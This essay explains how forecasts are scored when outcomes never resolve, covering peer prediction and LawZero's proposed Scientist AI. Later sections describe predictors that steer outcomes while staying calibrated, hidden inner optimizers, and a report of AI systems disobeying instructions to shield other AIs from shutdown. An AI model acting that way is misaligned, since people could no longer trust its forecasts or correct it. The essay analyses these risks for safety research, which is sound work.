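# Incentive compatibility versus statistical validity when scoring a predictor that is not strategic

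## How can a forecast be scored if its outcome will never be known?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. To judge a forecaster, people normally wait for the outcome and then compute a score from the forecast and what happened. For some questions the outcome will never be known, so since the mid-2000s economists and computer scientists have designed scores that compare forecasts with one another instead. Most of these scores were designed for self-interested people, who might misreport if doing so improved their score, and the main aim was to make honesty the best strategy. Scoring an AI model that states probabilities and has no stake in its score may not require that protection. It may simply require a score that is better for good forecasts than for bad ones.

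### Scoring against the outcome

For plain answers, accuracy is the share that are correct. Probabilities are harder to score, because a 70% forecast of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains. One check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) ran this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

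Good calibration is not enough, though. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which days to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal as sharpness subject to calibration, which means that the probabilities should be as close to 0 or 1 as possible while still matching the observed frequencies.

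The Brier score depends on both. Each possible outcome is counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry. A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts. In Brier's example, it rains on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scores 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

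Brier also worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, working out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would do. His score leaves little room for it. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates to 90% she can expect 0.50, and if she claims certainty, 0.60. In general, where *p* is the probability of the event and *q* is the report, the expected score is

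2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)².

Nothing she says affects the first term. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honesty is her best policy.

A proper scoring rule is a score that depends on the outcome and whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability she actually holds. Common examples are the Brier score and the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. All proper scoring rules take two inputs. Gneiting and Raftery write the score as S(*P*, *x*), where *P* is the forecast and *x* is the event that occurs, so the score can't be calculated without *x*.

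Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways of scoring unverifiable reports, points out that even a small chance of checking a forecast preserves the incentive to report honestly. A funder could ask for the odds that each of ten studies will replicate, knowing it has the resources to repeat perhaps one, and honest answers would still be best. Lehmann advises scoring against the truth whenever it is available. The difficulty begins when there is no chance of checking, or when the check would come too late to be useful.

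### Questions that never resolve

Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened had someone acted differently, such as how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 under a mask mandate that the government never imposed. Those deaths can never be counted, so a forecast of them cannot be scored against the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why the mandate's effect is not the difference between two conditional forecasts, one for deaths if the mandate passes and one for deaths if it does not. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are already rising, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may reasonably predict more deaths if the mandate passes. Scoring the forecast whose condition comes true therefore does not score an estimate of the mandate's effect, which is what a policy-maker cares about.

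When a cause is hidden, the event has already happened and a true answer exists, but the evidence is missing. The origin of COVID-19 is an example. A panel of 27 experts studied it for more than three years and reported in June 2025 that much of the information it needed had never been provided, and that both a spillover from animals and a laboratory leak remained possible (WHO, 2025). A detective who was not at the scene has a similar problem and must rely on witnesses. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) motivates its scoring scheme with the example of a platform that must decide whether a post is misinformation, often with no authoritative answer to consult.

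Other events are too distant to wait for. Karger and colleagues give the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and practised forecasters estimated long-term risks to humanity, but they also answered some near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses 38 of these that have resolved, and they show that both groups underestimated AI progress. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, domain experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result that language models achieved, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had given it 9.3%. The forecasts of catastrophe in the more distant future may contain equally large errors, which can't be detected yet because the outcomes are unknown.

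### Scoring against other forecasts

A no-ground-truth score is a way to score a forecast or answer without knowing the true outcome. It usually depends on what others, called peers, have said about the same question. A peer may be another person, another model, or another sample from the same model.

The simplest such score is output agreement, which gives one point if a peer gives the same answer and nothing otherwise. It comes from a 2004 computer game in which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish showed two strangers the same picture, asked each to label it, and rewarded them when the labels matched. Scoring the labels did not require knowing what the picture showed. The game cheaply produced image labels that were badly needed for machine learning, and its designers ruled out certain words and paired players at random to make collusion harder.

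The same idea extends to probabilities. Karger and colleagues split forecasters into two teams and propose prizes that shrink as the squared distance between a forecaster's probability and the other team's median grows. If a forecaster says 70% and the other team's median is 60%, her squared distance is 0.1², or 0.01. The calculation resembles the Brier score, but the other team's median replaces the outcome, so the score's usefulness depends on how good a substitute that median is.

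Output agreement can be a poor way to score reports. Lehmann imagines a player who sees a picture of a lynx and knows that it is an Iberian lynx. Few partners will know that, so the player does better by typing "lynx". Players are therefore rewarded for guessing the majority's answer, and whatever only one person knows tends to go unreported. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that players who can coordinate may also all submit the same report, whatever they have seen, and each receive the maximum score. Much of the later research, on peer prediction mechanisms, tries to design scores that prevent such tricks.

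### Two standards for a score

Answering "Iberian lynx" is a problem only if the player wants points. A strategic predictor chooses its reports for their effect on its score or on the world. The player who types "lynx" does it for the score. As an example of an effect on the world, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game. The strategy may be harder to notice when a manager asks staff for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. Lehmann observes that if staff are paid for good forecasts at the end of the quarter, the most profitable answer is zero, because a bankrupt firm would not pay them.

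A non-strategic predictor reports the probability it has arrived at, regardless of how the report will affect its score or anything else. A player of this kind types "Iberian lynx" even though it loses the point. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose deliberately building such a predictor, which they call Scientist AI. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it would state probabilities without pursuing any goal through them. They note that an honest predictor can still be mistaken because its data were thin or its starting assumptions bad. Someone therefore still has to measure its accuracy, and for a question that never resolves, that requires some kind of no-ground-truth score.

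A method for scoring forecasts whose outcomes will never be known can be judged on two separate properties, incentive compatibility and statistical validity. A method is incentive compatible if, under stated assumptions, a participant who wants a high score does best by reporting truthfully. This property concerns what one predictor would gain by changing its report. Statistical validity is the degree to which scores track accuracy in a given population of predictors and questions. It concerns differences between predictors, taking their reports as given.

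When outcomes are known, the same scoring rule can both encourage honesty and rank competing forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery list both uses, and the formula for the expected Brier score shows why they are compatible. It includes the term 2(*q* − *p*)², where *q* is the reported probability. This term is the expected penalty for misreporting if *p* is the forecaster's own belief, and for inaccuracy if *p* is the real chance of the event. Over enough questions, the more accurate predictor should therefore score better, provided everyone answers the same ones.

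When outcomes are unknown, a score can be statistically valid without being incentive-compatible. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and are scored by output agreement, which gives a point for each answer that matches a peer's. A typical peer is right 80% of the time on 90 ordinary questions but only 20% of the time on the other ten, which are trick questions. Model A is right 90% of the time on both kinds and model B 60%, and their errors are independent of the peer's. On average A will score about 69 points and B about 55, so the score ranks them correctly. But if A could recognise the trick questions and were trying to maximise its points, it could raise its average to about 74 by reporting the opposite of its actual prediction on those ten. The score is therefore valid for these two models on these questions but not incentive-compatible, which matters only if A would change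 its answers to gain points.

A scoring mechanism can also preserve incentives but measure quality poorly. Adding a large random bonus to every participant's score doesn't change the incentive to be honest for anyone who cares only about the average payoff, but it makes the ranking in any one round mostly luck. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, illustrate this with school grades, noting that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use "measurement integrity" to mean how reliably a mechanism's rewards measure the quality of the reports, which is closely related to statistical validity. They argue that in many applications, fair rewards matter at least as much as incentive-compatible ones. Most theoretical work has nonetheless focused on incentives.

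That priority made sense when the participants were people whose pay depended on the score. It makes less obvious sense for a model that only computes a probability. But scores for AI models are seldom used only for measurement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a peer-based score to tell more truthful language models from less truthful ones. It then uses the same score for training, by picking out the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and training a model to favour the high-scoring kind. This training pushes the model towards higher scores even if it has no goal of raising them. Which of the two standards matters for a model with no stake in its score, and does the answer change once someone trains the model on that score?

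## What does a truthful-equilibrium guarantee promise?

When a score depends on what other people report, whether honesty is a participant's best choice depends on what those people do. For scores that don't use ground truth, economists therefore prove a conditional guarantee, which is that honesty is best if the others are honest too. A proper scoring rule guarantees more because, as Lehmann points out, a forecaster scored against the outcome does best by being honest whatever anyone else reports.

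### Why matching a peer is not enough

Suppose the true answer is "yes" on 10% of questions. Each forecaster privately sees an answer, which economists call her signal, that is right 80% of the time. Given the true answer, forecasters' errors are independent of each other. Out of 100 questions, a forecaster will see "yes" on about 26, including eight of the ten where the true answer is "yes" and 18 of the 90 where it is "no".

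Take a forecaster who has just seen "yes". The chance that "yes" is true is 8 in 26, or 0.308. An honest peer says "yes" 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so the chance that the peer says "yes" is

0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 = 0.385.

Under output agreement, a forecaster whose honest answer is "yes" earns 0.385 points on average for answering "yes" and 0.615 for answering "no", so she does better by lying. If all forecasters reason this way, nobody will report "yes".

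Being truthful here means reporting the signal, so this forecaster is truthful if she says "yes", even though she thinks "no" is more than twice as likely to be correct.

### Treating an answer as a bet

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a way around the problem and named it the peer-prediction method. In one of their examples, an eBay buyer has a bad experience with a highly rated seller but still expects the next buyer to be happy.

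The forecaster only has to report what she saw, and the method treats her answer as a prediction of what a peer will say. The organiser knows how common each true answer is and how reliable the forecasters are, so he can use her answer to calculate the probability that the peer will say "yes". He then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the peer's actual answer.

In the example, answering "yes" amounts to forecasting a 38.5% chance that the peer will say "yes", and answering "no" amounts to forecasting a 21.6% chance. If she saw "yes", she believes the chance is 38.5%, so answering "yes" gives her the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. If the score is the logarithm of the probability, so that higher is better, she expects −0.67 from answering truthfully and −0.74 from lying.

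The log-ratio score, which Qiu and colleagues use to compare language models, subtracts a baseline from this:

log P(peer's answer | my answer) − log P(peer's answer).

The baseline is the log probability of the peer's answer before taking hers into account. She can't affect it, so her incentives stay the same, but the result is easier to read. It is positive if her answer made the peer's answer less surprising and zero if it made no difference. A peer says "yes" 26% of the time overall, which gives these scores in natural logarithms:

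| | Peer says "yes" | Peer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| She says "yes" | +0.392 | −0.184 |
| She says "no" | −0.184 | +0.057 |

If she saw "yes", she expects a score of about +0.037 for answering "yes" and −0.036 for "no". If she saw "no", she expects +0.005 for "no" and −0.060 for "yes". The truthful answer now has the higher expected score in both cases. Answering "no" is still the most likely way to agree with a peer, but that agreement adds little to her score because peers say "no" 74% of the time anyway.

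### What the theorem proves

Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium under their method. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant expects to gain by changing strategy alone, and in a strict one, anyone who does so expects to lose. Later papers usually call it a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because each participant has private information and must work out what it implies about the others. A truthful equilibrium is one in which everyone reports honestly.

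The proof requires a shared prior, meaning that the participants and the organiser start from the same probabilities. Suppose the organiser uses the table above, but one forecaster privately believes that "yes" is true on only 2% of questions. After seeing "yes", she puts the chance of a peer saying "yes" at 24.5%, not 38.5%. She expects −0.043 from telling the truth and −0.002 from lying, so she lies.

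Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report their own priors, ideally before they see the product. Qiu and colleagues, who call the shared prior unrealistic, prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when priors differ. Their result requires many participants and many models supplying the probabilities, and all their priors must be drawn independently from the same population.

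Signals must also be related, so that what one participant sees changes her forecast of what another will report. Here the forecast moves from 21.6% to 38.5%. If forecasters were right only half the time, the forecast would not move, so every report would score zero and honesty would have no advantage.

The guarantee also requires that the person reporting have no other useful information that the organiser ignores. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. The organiser asks only for her own opinion, so she may distort it to bring his forecast of the next report closer to her own.

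Finally, the theory assumes that participants care only about their expected score. This excludes people like the diner in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), who misreports a restaurant's quality because she wants it to have more customers.

### Asking people what others will say

An organiser often doesn't know the prior. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how the organiser can instead either ask the participants for the missing information or give them many similar questions.

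In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

In the example, forecasters who saw "yes" predict that 38.5% of the others will say "yes", and those who saw "no" predict 21.6%. If "yes" is true, about 80% of a large crowd will say "yes", far more than either group predicted. If "yes" is false, about 20% will, just below the second group's prediction and about half the first group's. Prelec's score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A forecaster who saw "yes" expects a score of about +0.13 for saying "yes" and −0.31 for saying "no".

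The organiser does not need to know the 10% or the 80%, but the participants must still share a prior. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) adds that even the proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires infinitely many participants. Asking participants for predictions also burdens them, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people are good enough at reasoning about probabilities.

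### Equilibria in which nobody is honest

The theorem covers only one person changing her report while everyone else stays honest, so it doesn't rule out the whole group doing something different. If the organiser uses the log-ratio table and every forecaster says "yes" to every question, each earns 0.392 per question. Anyone who answers differently gets −0.184, so this is also a strict equilibrium. Honest forecasters average only about 0.013 per question, so the group earns roughly 29 times as much by ignoring its signals.

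Economists call such an equilibrium uninformative, because the reports don't depend on what anyone saw. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings about the simplest case, in which two participants answer one yes-or-no question and the scorer has no information beyond their answers. Any incentive-compatible score then has an uninformative equilibrium in which participants score higher than they would by being honest. Kong and colleagues showed that with larger groups and yes-or-no signals, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a slight change to the original method can make participants score higher in the honest equilibrium than in any other.

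Another remedy is to take the probabilities from the answers people actually give. If everyone always says "yes", a peer's "yes" is certain with or without my answer, so the log-ratio score is log 1 − log 1, or zero. Qiu and colleagues do this by also scoring the models that supply the probabilities on how well they predict the answers. Given a shared prior, no equilibrium then gives a participant a higher score than the honest one does. In the self-resolving markets of Srinivasan and colleagues, the uninformative equilibrium also remains, but it pays nothing to anyone after the first trader.

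In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a simpler method for participants who answer several similar yes-or-no questions. As Shnayder and colleagues describe it, a participant gains a point if she and a peer agree on one question, and loses a point if her answer to a second question matches the peer's answer to a third. Because the second and third questions are unrelated, the penalty measures how often the pair would agree by chance.

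Honest forecasters in the example agree 68% of the time on the same question and 61.5% of the time across different questions, for an average gain of 0.065. Forecasters who always say "yes" agree every time in both cases and gain nothing. A forecaster who has just seen "yes" doesn't know whether that question will count towards the reward or the penalty. Truthfully saying "yes" has a 0.385 chance of a match if the question counts towards the reward and a 0.26 chance if it counts towards the penalty, a difference of 0.125. For falsely saying "no", the chances are 0.615 and 0.74, a difference of −0.125.

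Shnayder and colleagues call this mechanism strongly truthful, because honesty pays more than any other joint strategy except one that relabels the answers. If everyone says "no" on seeing "yes" and vice versa, every match remains a match, so the group in the example would earn exactly the same while being right 20% of the time instead of 80%. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms designed without knowledge of the prior, honesty can never pay strictly more than agreed relabelling.

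Counting exact matches may not be strongly truthful when there are more than two possible answers. It still is if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely from a peer, but Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades on a large online-course platform violate this condition. After deciding that an essay deserves 4 out of 5, a grader may well think a peer is more likely than before to give it a 5. The correlated agreement mechanism that Shnayder and colleagues propose therefore gives credit for any pair of answers that tend to occur together.

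Informed truthfulness is a slightly weaker guarantee. No joint strategy scores higher than honesty, and strategies that ignore the signals score strictly lower, but some dishonest strategies may tie with honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that ties can be avoided when one participant deviates if no two answers have the same pattern of positive correlations with a peer's answers. Otherwise, the participant could swap one answer for the other without lowering their score.

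These mechanisms require a supply of similar questions with independent signals, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that participants don't necessarily have one. Labelling thousands of images fits this requirement well, but asking about the origin of COVID-19 does not.

### What people did when paid this way

Miller and colleagues thought people would be drawn to the honest equilibrium anyway, because they have few chances to collude or prefer to tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 1,988 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market. Players imagined they were children collecting sweets at Halloween from one of two equally likely types of house. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told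 a clown which kind it was. The clown paid according to that claim and the other players' claims. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds, unable to talk but able to see a summary of earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

In the first version, a player could expect $0.91 a round if everyone was honest, $1.20 if everyone always claimed gummy bears, and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. The share of games in which all three players followed the M&M's strategy rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% ended with everyone honest. The experimenters then made both unanimous claims pay the same, hoping to make coordination harder, but 36% of games still settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

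With four players, the experimenters could make unanimous claims unattractive by paying $0.15 a round for them, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of games settled on a unanimous claim, but none settled on honesty, either in this version or in another four-player version that removed the unanimous equilibria. By contrast, when 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

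This is good evidence that people may fail to reach a truthful equilibrium, even one that pays more than the obvious alternatives, but weaker evidence that peer prediction makes people less honest in general. The players on flat pay also had no one to coordinate with, so the comparison changed both the payment and the chance to coordinate. Telling the truth took no effort, and the instructions presented misreporting as perfectly acceptable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the same group together turned a one-off game into a repeated one, which may have equilibria of its own. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players about the truthful equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have reason to.

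Other experiments had better results. *Trick or Treat* cites a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum determined their rewards. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from lists in which a third of the items were invented. Those whose pay depended on the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative equilibria caused no apparent trouble, perhaps because there were many possible answers to coordinate on. Lehmann considers the experimental evidence as a whole limited and generally weak, largely because most of the mechanisms are too complicated to explain to participants.

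### Honest reports and accurate ones

Even if everyone reports honestly, the theorem does not guarantee that more accurate participants will score higher. Burrell and Schoenebeck observe that designers usually describe a mechanism by its equilibrium and the assumptions behind it, and that neither establishes that the mechanism's rewards measure the quality of reports.

The running example contains a counterexample. Suppose one forecaster ignores her signal and says "no" to every question, while her peers honestly report what they see. She is right 90% of the time and they are right 80%. Under the log-ratio table, she averages about −0.005 a question, and they average +0.013 when scored against one another. This is partly reasonable, because only their answers contain information about particular questions. But anyone who used the scores to find the forecaster with the most correct answers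 would pick the wrong one.

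## Why might that guarantee matter little for a predictor with no goals?

A truthful-equilibrium guarantee is useful when participants choose whichever report pays more. A weather model calculates its forecast from pressures and temperatures, so if it prints 70%, it would print 70% whatever anyone paid for the answer. Its users therefore learn nothing about the forecast from a proof that the payments favour honesty.

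The guarantee concerns which reports a predictor would choose to improve its score, so it matters little for a predictor that doesn't choose its reports that way. A score can still help people decide which of two such models to believe when the models disagree about a question that will never resolve. But it can only help if higher-scoring models tend to be more accurate, so validity matters more than incentives for these predictors.

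One could object that a score that rewards honesty also rewards accuracy, as a proper scoring rule does. This objection can be answered with simple arithmetic. One could also doubt that any predictor capable enough to be worth consulting is free of strategy, and that doubt is much harder to settle.

### Honest incentives with a useless ranking

Let S(*r*, *others*) be a forecaster's score when she reports *r*, and add a bonus *h*(*others*) that depends only on what the other forecasters report. If she is choosing between *r* and *r*′, the difference in her expected score is

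E[S(*r*, *others*) + *h*(*others*)] − E[S(*r*′, *others*) + *h*(*others*)] = E[S(*r*, *others*)] − E[S(*r*′, *others*)].

The bonus cancels, so honesty remains an equilibrium if it was one before. The baseline in the log-ratio score is harmless for the same reason. But different forecasters can receive different bonuses, which can make the gap between their scores almost anything.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat answer yes-or-no questions on which "yes" is true half the time. Ann is right 90% of the time, Bob 80% and Cat 60%, and their errors are independent. Each earns the average of their output-agreement scores against the other two. Because the two answers are equally common, nobody has a reason to lie, and the scores rank the three correctly. Now suppose each also earns a bonus whenever the other two agree with each other.

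| | Share correct | Output agreement | With a bonus of half a point | With a bonus of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 0.66 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Bob | 80% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| Cat | 60% | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.31 |

With the half-point bonus, all three receive half a point for each pair that agrees, so their scores are identical on every question. Lying would still lower Ann's average from 0.94 to 0.62, but the scores don't show who is best. With a full-point bonus, the ranking reverses. Cat scores highest because her bonus depends on Ann and Bob agreeing, and they are the pair most likely to agree. Asking more questions would not fix this, though it would if the bonus were random.

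A constant payment is a cruder example. If everyone gets a dollar whatever they report, nobody gains by lying, but the payment measures nothing. Nobody loses by lying either, whereas Ann, Bob and Cat each do strictly worse if they lie.

A score can also rank honest forecasters correctly without being incentive compatible, as output agreement does on the earlier questions where "yes" is true only 10% of the time. If the peer is honest and right 80% of the time, honest forecasters who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time will match the peer on 74%, 68% and 56% of questions, so the score ranks them correctly. But it also rewards lying, because the forecaster who is right 80% of the time would match the peer more often by saying "no" after seeing "yes".

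If these forecasters cared about points, they might all end up saying "no" to everything. Their answers would then always match, and the points could no longer rank them. A designer therefore has to give strategic participants an incentive to report honestly before a ranking is useful. A predictor that states the probability it has computed reports honestly without an incentive, so the argument depends on whether such a predictor can exist.

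### A predictor designed to have no stake

The most developed proposal for one is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025. Given a statement and some context, its predictor returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues want this number to approximate a Bayesian posterior, written

P(*y* | *x*, *D*),

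where *y* is the statement, *x* the context and *D* a fixed set of data. To compute it exactly, one would begin with every possible causal model of the world, give more weight to models with short descriptions, reweight them all by how well they explain the data, and average their answers. Nobody can do that calculation, so the plan is to train a neural network on an objective that reaches its minimum only at the posterior.

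One definition of honesty is being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The predictor's answers depend only on its starting assumptions, the type of model and the data, not on any preference about what the answers will lead to.

A preference can enter through the training objective without anyone intending it. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, contrasts a classifier trained on the ordinary log score with one whose designers count one class double, and describes the second as having a preference. If rain counts double, the report that optimises the expected score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the real chance of rain, so the classifier will learn to report 46% when the chance is 30%, even though it has no plan to exaggerate.

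Two features of the design are meant to keep preferences out of the predictor. In one, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, software would convert every data source into two kinds of statements, marked by different syntax. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a communication act, a record that someone said something at a certain time and place. For example, a Flat Earth Society web page would enter the data as the true statement that the society made a claim, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the claim itself is true. Users would ask their questions in the factual syntax, to get a probability that the Earth is flat instead of a guess at what somebody would say about it.

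The other feature is consequence-invariant training. Training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor for the effects that its published answers have or that anyone expects them to have. This rule covers the objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers may record what happened after deployment and add it to the data for a later model, but they may not use it to adjust the current one.

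This restriction even rules out rewarding a predictor for being right in future. Bengio said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast on AI risk, that people who had earlier proposed "oracles" (AIs that only answer questions) assumed oracles would have to be trained that way. An oracle rewarded for future accuracy could gain by lying now if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict.

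Bengio and colleagues give an example in which checking forecasts against outcomes would not expose the problem. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line at each turn, and the published forecast affects the move. If the predictor forecasts any chance from 25% to 75% of a step to the right, that becomes the real chance, so every forecast in this range is perfectly calibrated. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and all its forecasts would still be calibrated.

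Bengio and colleagues' formal definition rules out steering to +5 by symmetry. If nothing known before deployment distinguishes left from right, the forecast of a step to the right at +3 must equal the forecast of a step to the left at −3. Steering to +5 breaks this symmetry because it requires a push to the right in both places. Steering to 0 is still allowed because it pushes left at +3 and right at −3. They acknowledge this gap, and also that the property is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

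### What LawZero has built

So far the Scientist AI is mostly a set of requirements and arguments. The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and leaves the empirical tests to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls it a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

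Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan was to start with a "scrappy" version to which the mathematics probably would not apply. LawZero could train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also continue training a larger existing model on the new objective. That would be much cheaper and produce a more capable system, but the guarantees require training from scratch. In early experiments, it was hard to tell whether the new training reduced the models' capability. Most open models did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because they had overfitted to those benchmarks.

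In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to develop the system (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published that November, still described the honest AI as under construction.

The premise therefore has to be judged for existing models as well as the planned one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed with respect to that text, but that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around it can easily make it goal-directed. This makes the premise more plausible for a model that has only been pretrained than for the assistants people ask for forecasts.

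### Learning from people who have goals

Text comes from people who want to persuade, flatter or protect themselves, and a model that learns to continue that text may learn to do the same. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this much easier to explain as imitation of people than as a way of earning reward.

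Contextualization is the reply to this objection. If the data record only that somebody made a threat, a good explanation includes that person's motives, and the predictor can represent those motives without acting on them. But verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, while users will also ask about politics and psychology, where the data contain little except what people have said. In those subjects, the factual syntax might come to mean "what a well-informed person would say".

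To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever the network explains why someone claimed something, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. They expect the estimates to settle on real facts because one fact can explain many people's statements. If a drug works, for instance, that fact would account for trial reports, doctors' advice and patients' stories, which a model of what people say would have to explain separately. They treat this as an unproved premise to be tested. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named this premise when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He could not completely rule out that the meaning of these inferred variables would drift, and suggested designing evaluations to detect it.

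Such drift would be a problem of validity, not incentives. A predictor with no goals gains nothing by repeating a popular error when asked for facts, and rewarding honesty would not correct it. Worse, peers trained on the same text could make the same error and give the predictor a good score.

### Goals that nobody trained for

Training could also produce a network that pursues a goal internally, even though the objective never rewarded one. AI safety researchers call such a network an inner optimizer. It might answer accurately on the training data but distort the few answers that matter to its goal.

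Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

They group predictors by their fit to the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the networks are still random, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors.

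The inequality follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on the sizes of *C* and *R*, and nobody can calculate either. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. An inner optimizer would violate independence, because a single mechanism could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues answer that this pattern of errors, whatever its cause, would still be rare among networks that fit the data similarly well, and that training could favour it only by accident. That seems right if goals are unrelated to competence, but *C* could be large if the skills that make a network good at prediction also tend to make it pursue goals.

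The theorem also concerns only serious harm that takes sustained coordination, so a predictor that shaded a few forecasts towards popular answers would not count as dangerous. Such small distortions matter for scoring, and even a tiny bound does not rule them out.

### What "non-agentic" means

An earlier and less technical paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), was criticized on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often discuss new work. One commenter liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The commenter pointed out that it is easy to train a classifier that rates chess moves by quality, and that it differs from a chess-playing agent only in that someone labels the agent's outputs "moves".

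The same critic doubted that a training objective with a single best solution would leave the AI no choice in its answers. Several models of the world might fit the data equally well but give different answers to other questions, and a superintelligent system could pick whichever model it preferred without anyone noticing. In theory the posterior prevents this, because it averages over all the models that fit. But a real network only approximates that average, and could give one model too much weight.

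Another commenter argued in defence that a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent the more its training depends on outcomes, the longer developers measure those outcomes, and the tighter the feedback between the system and the world. An AI trained on a company's share price over several years would be near the high end of this risk, and one whose training signal depends directly on its outputs, not on their effects, would be near the low end.

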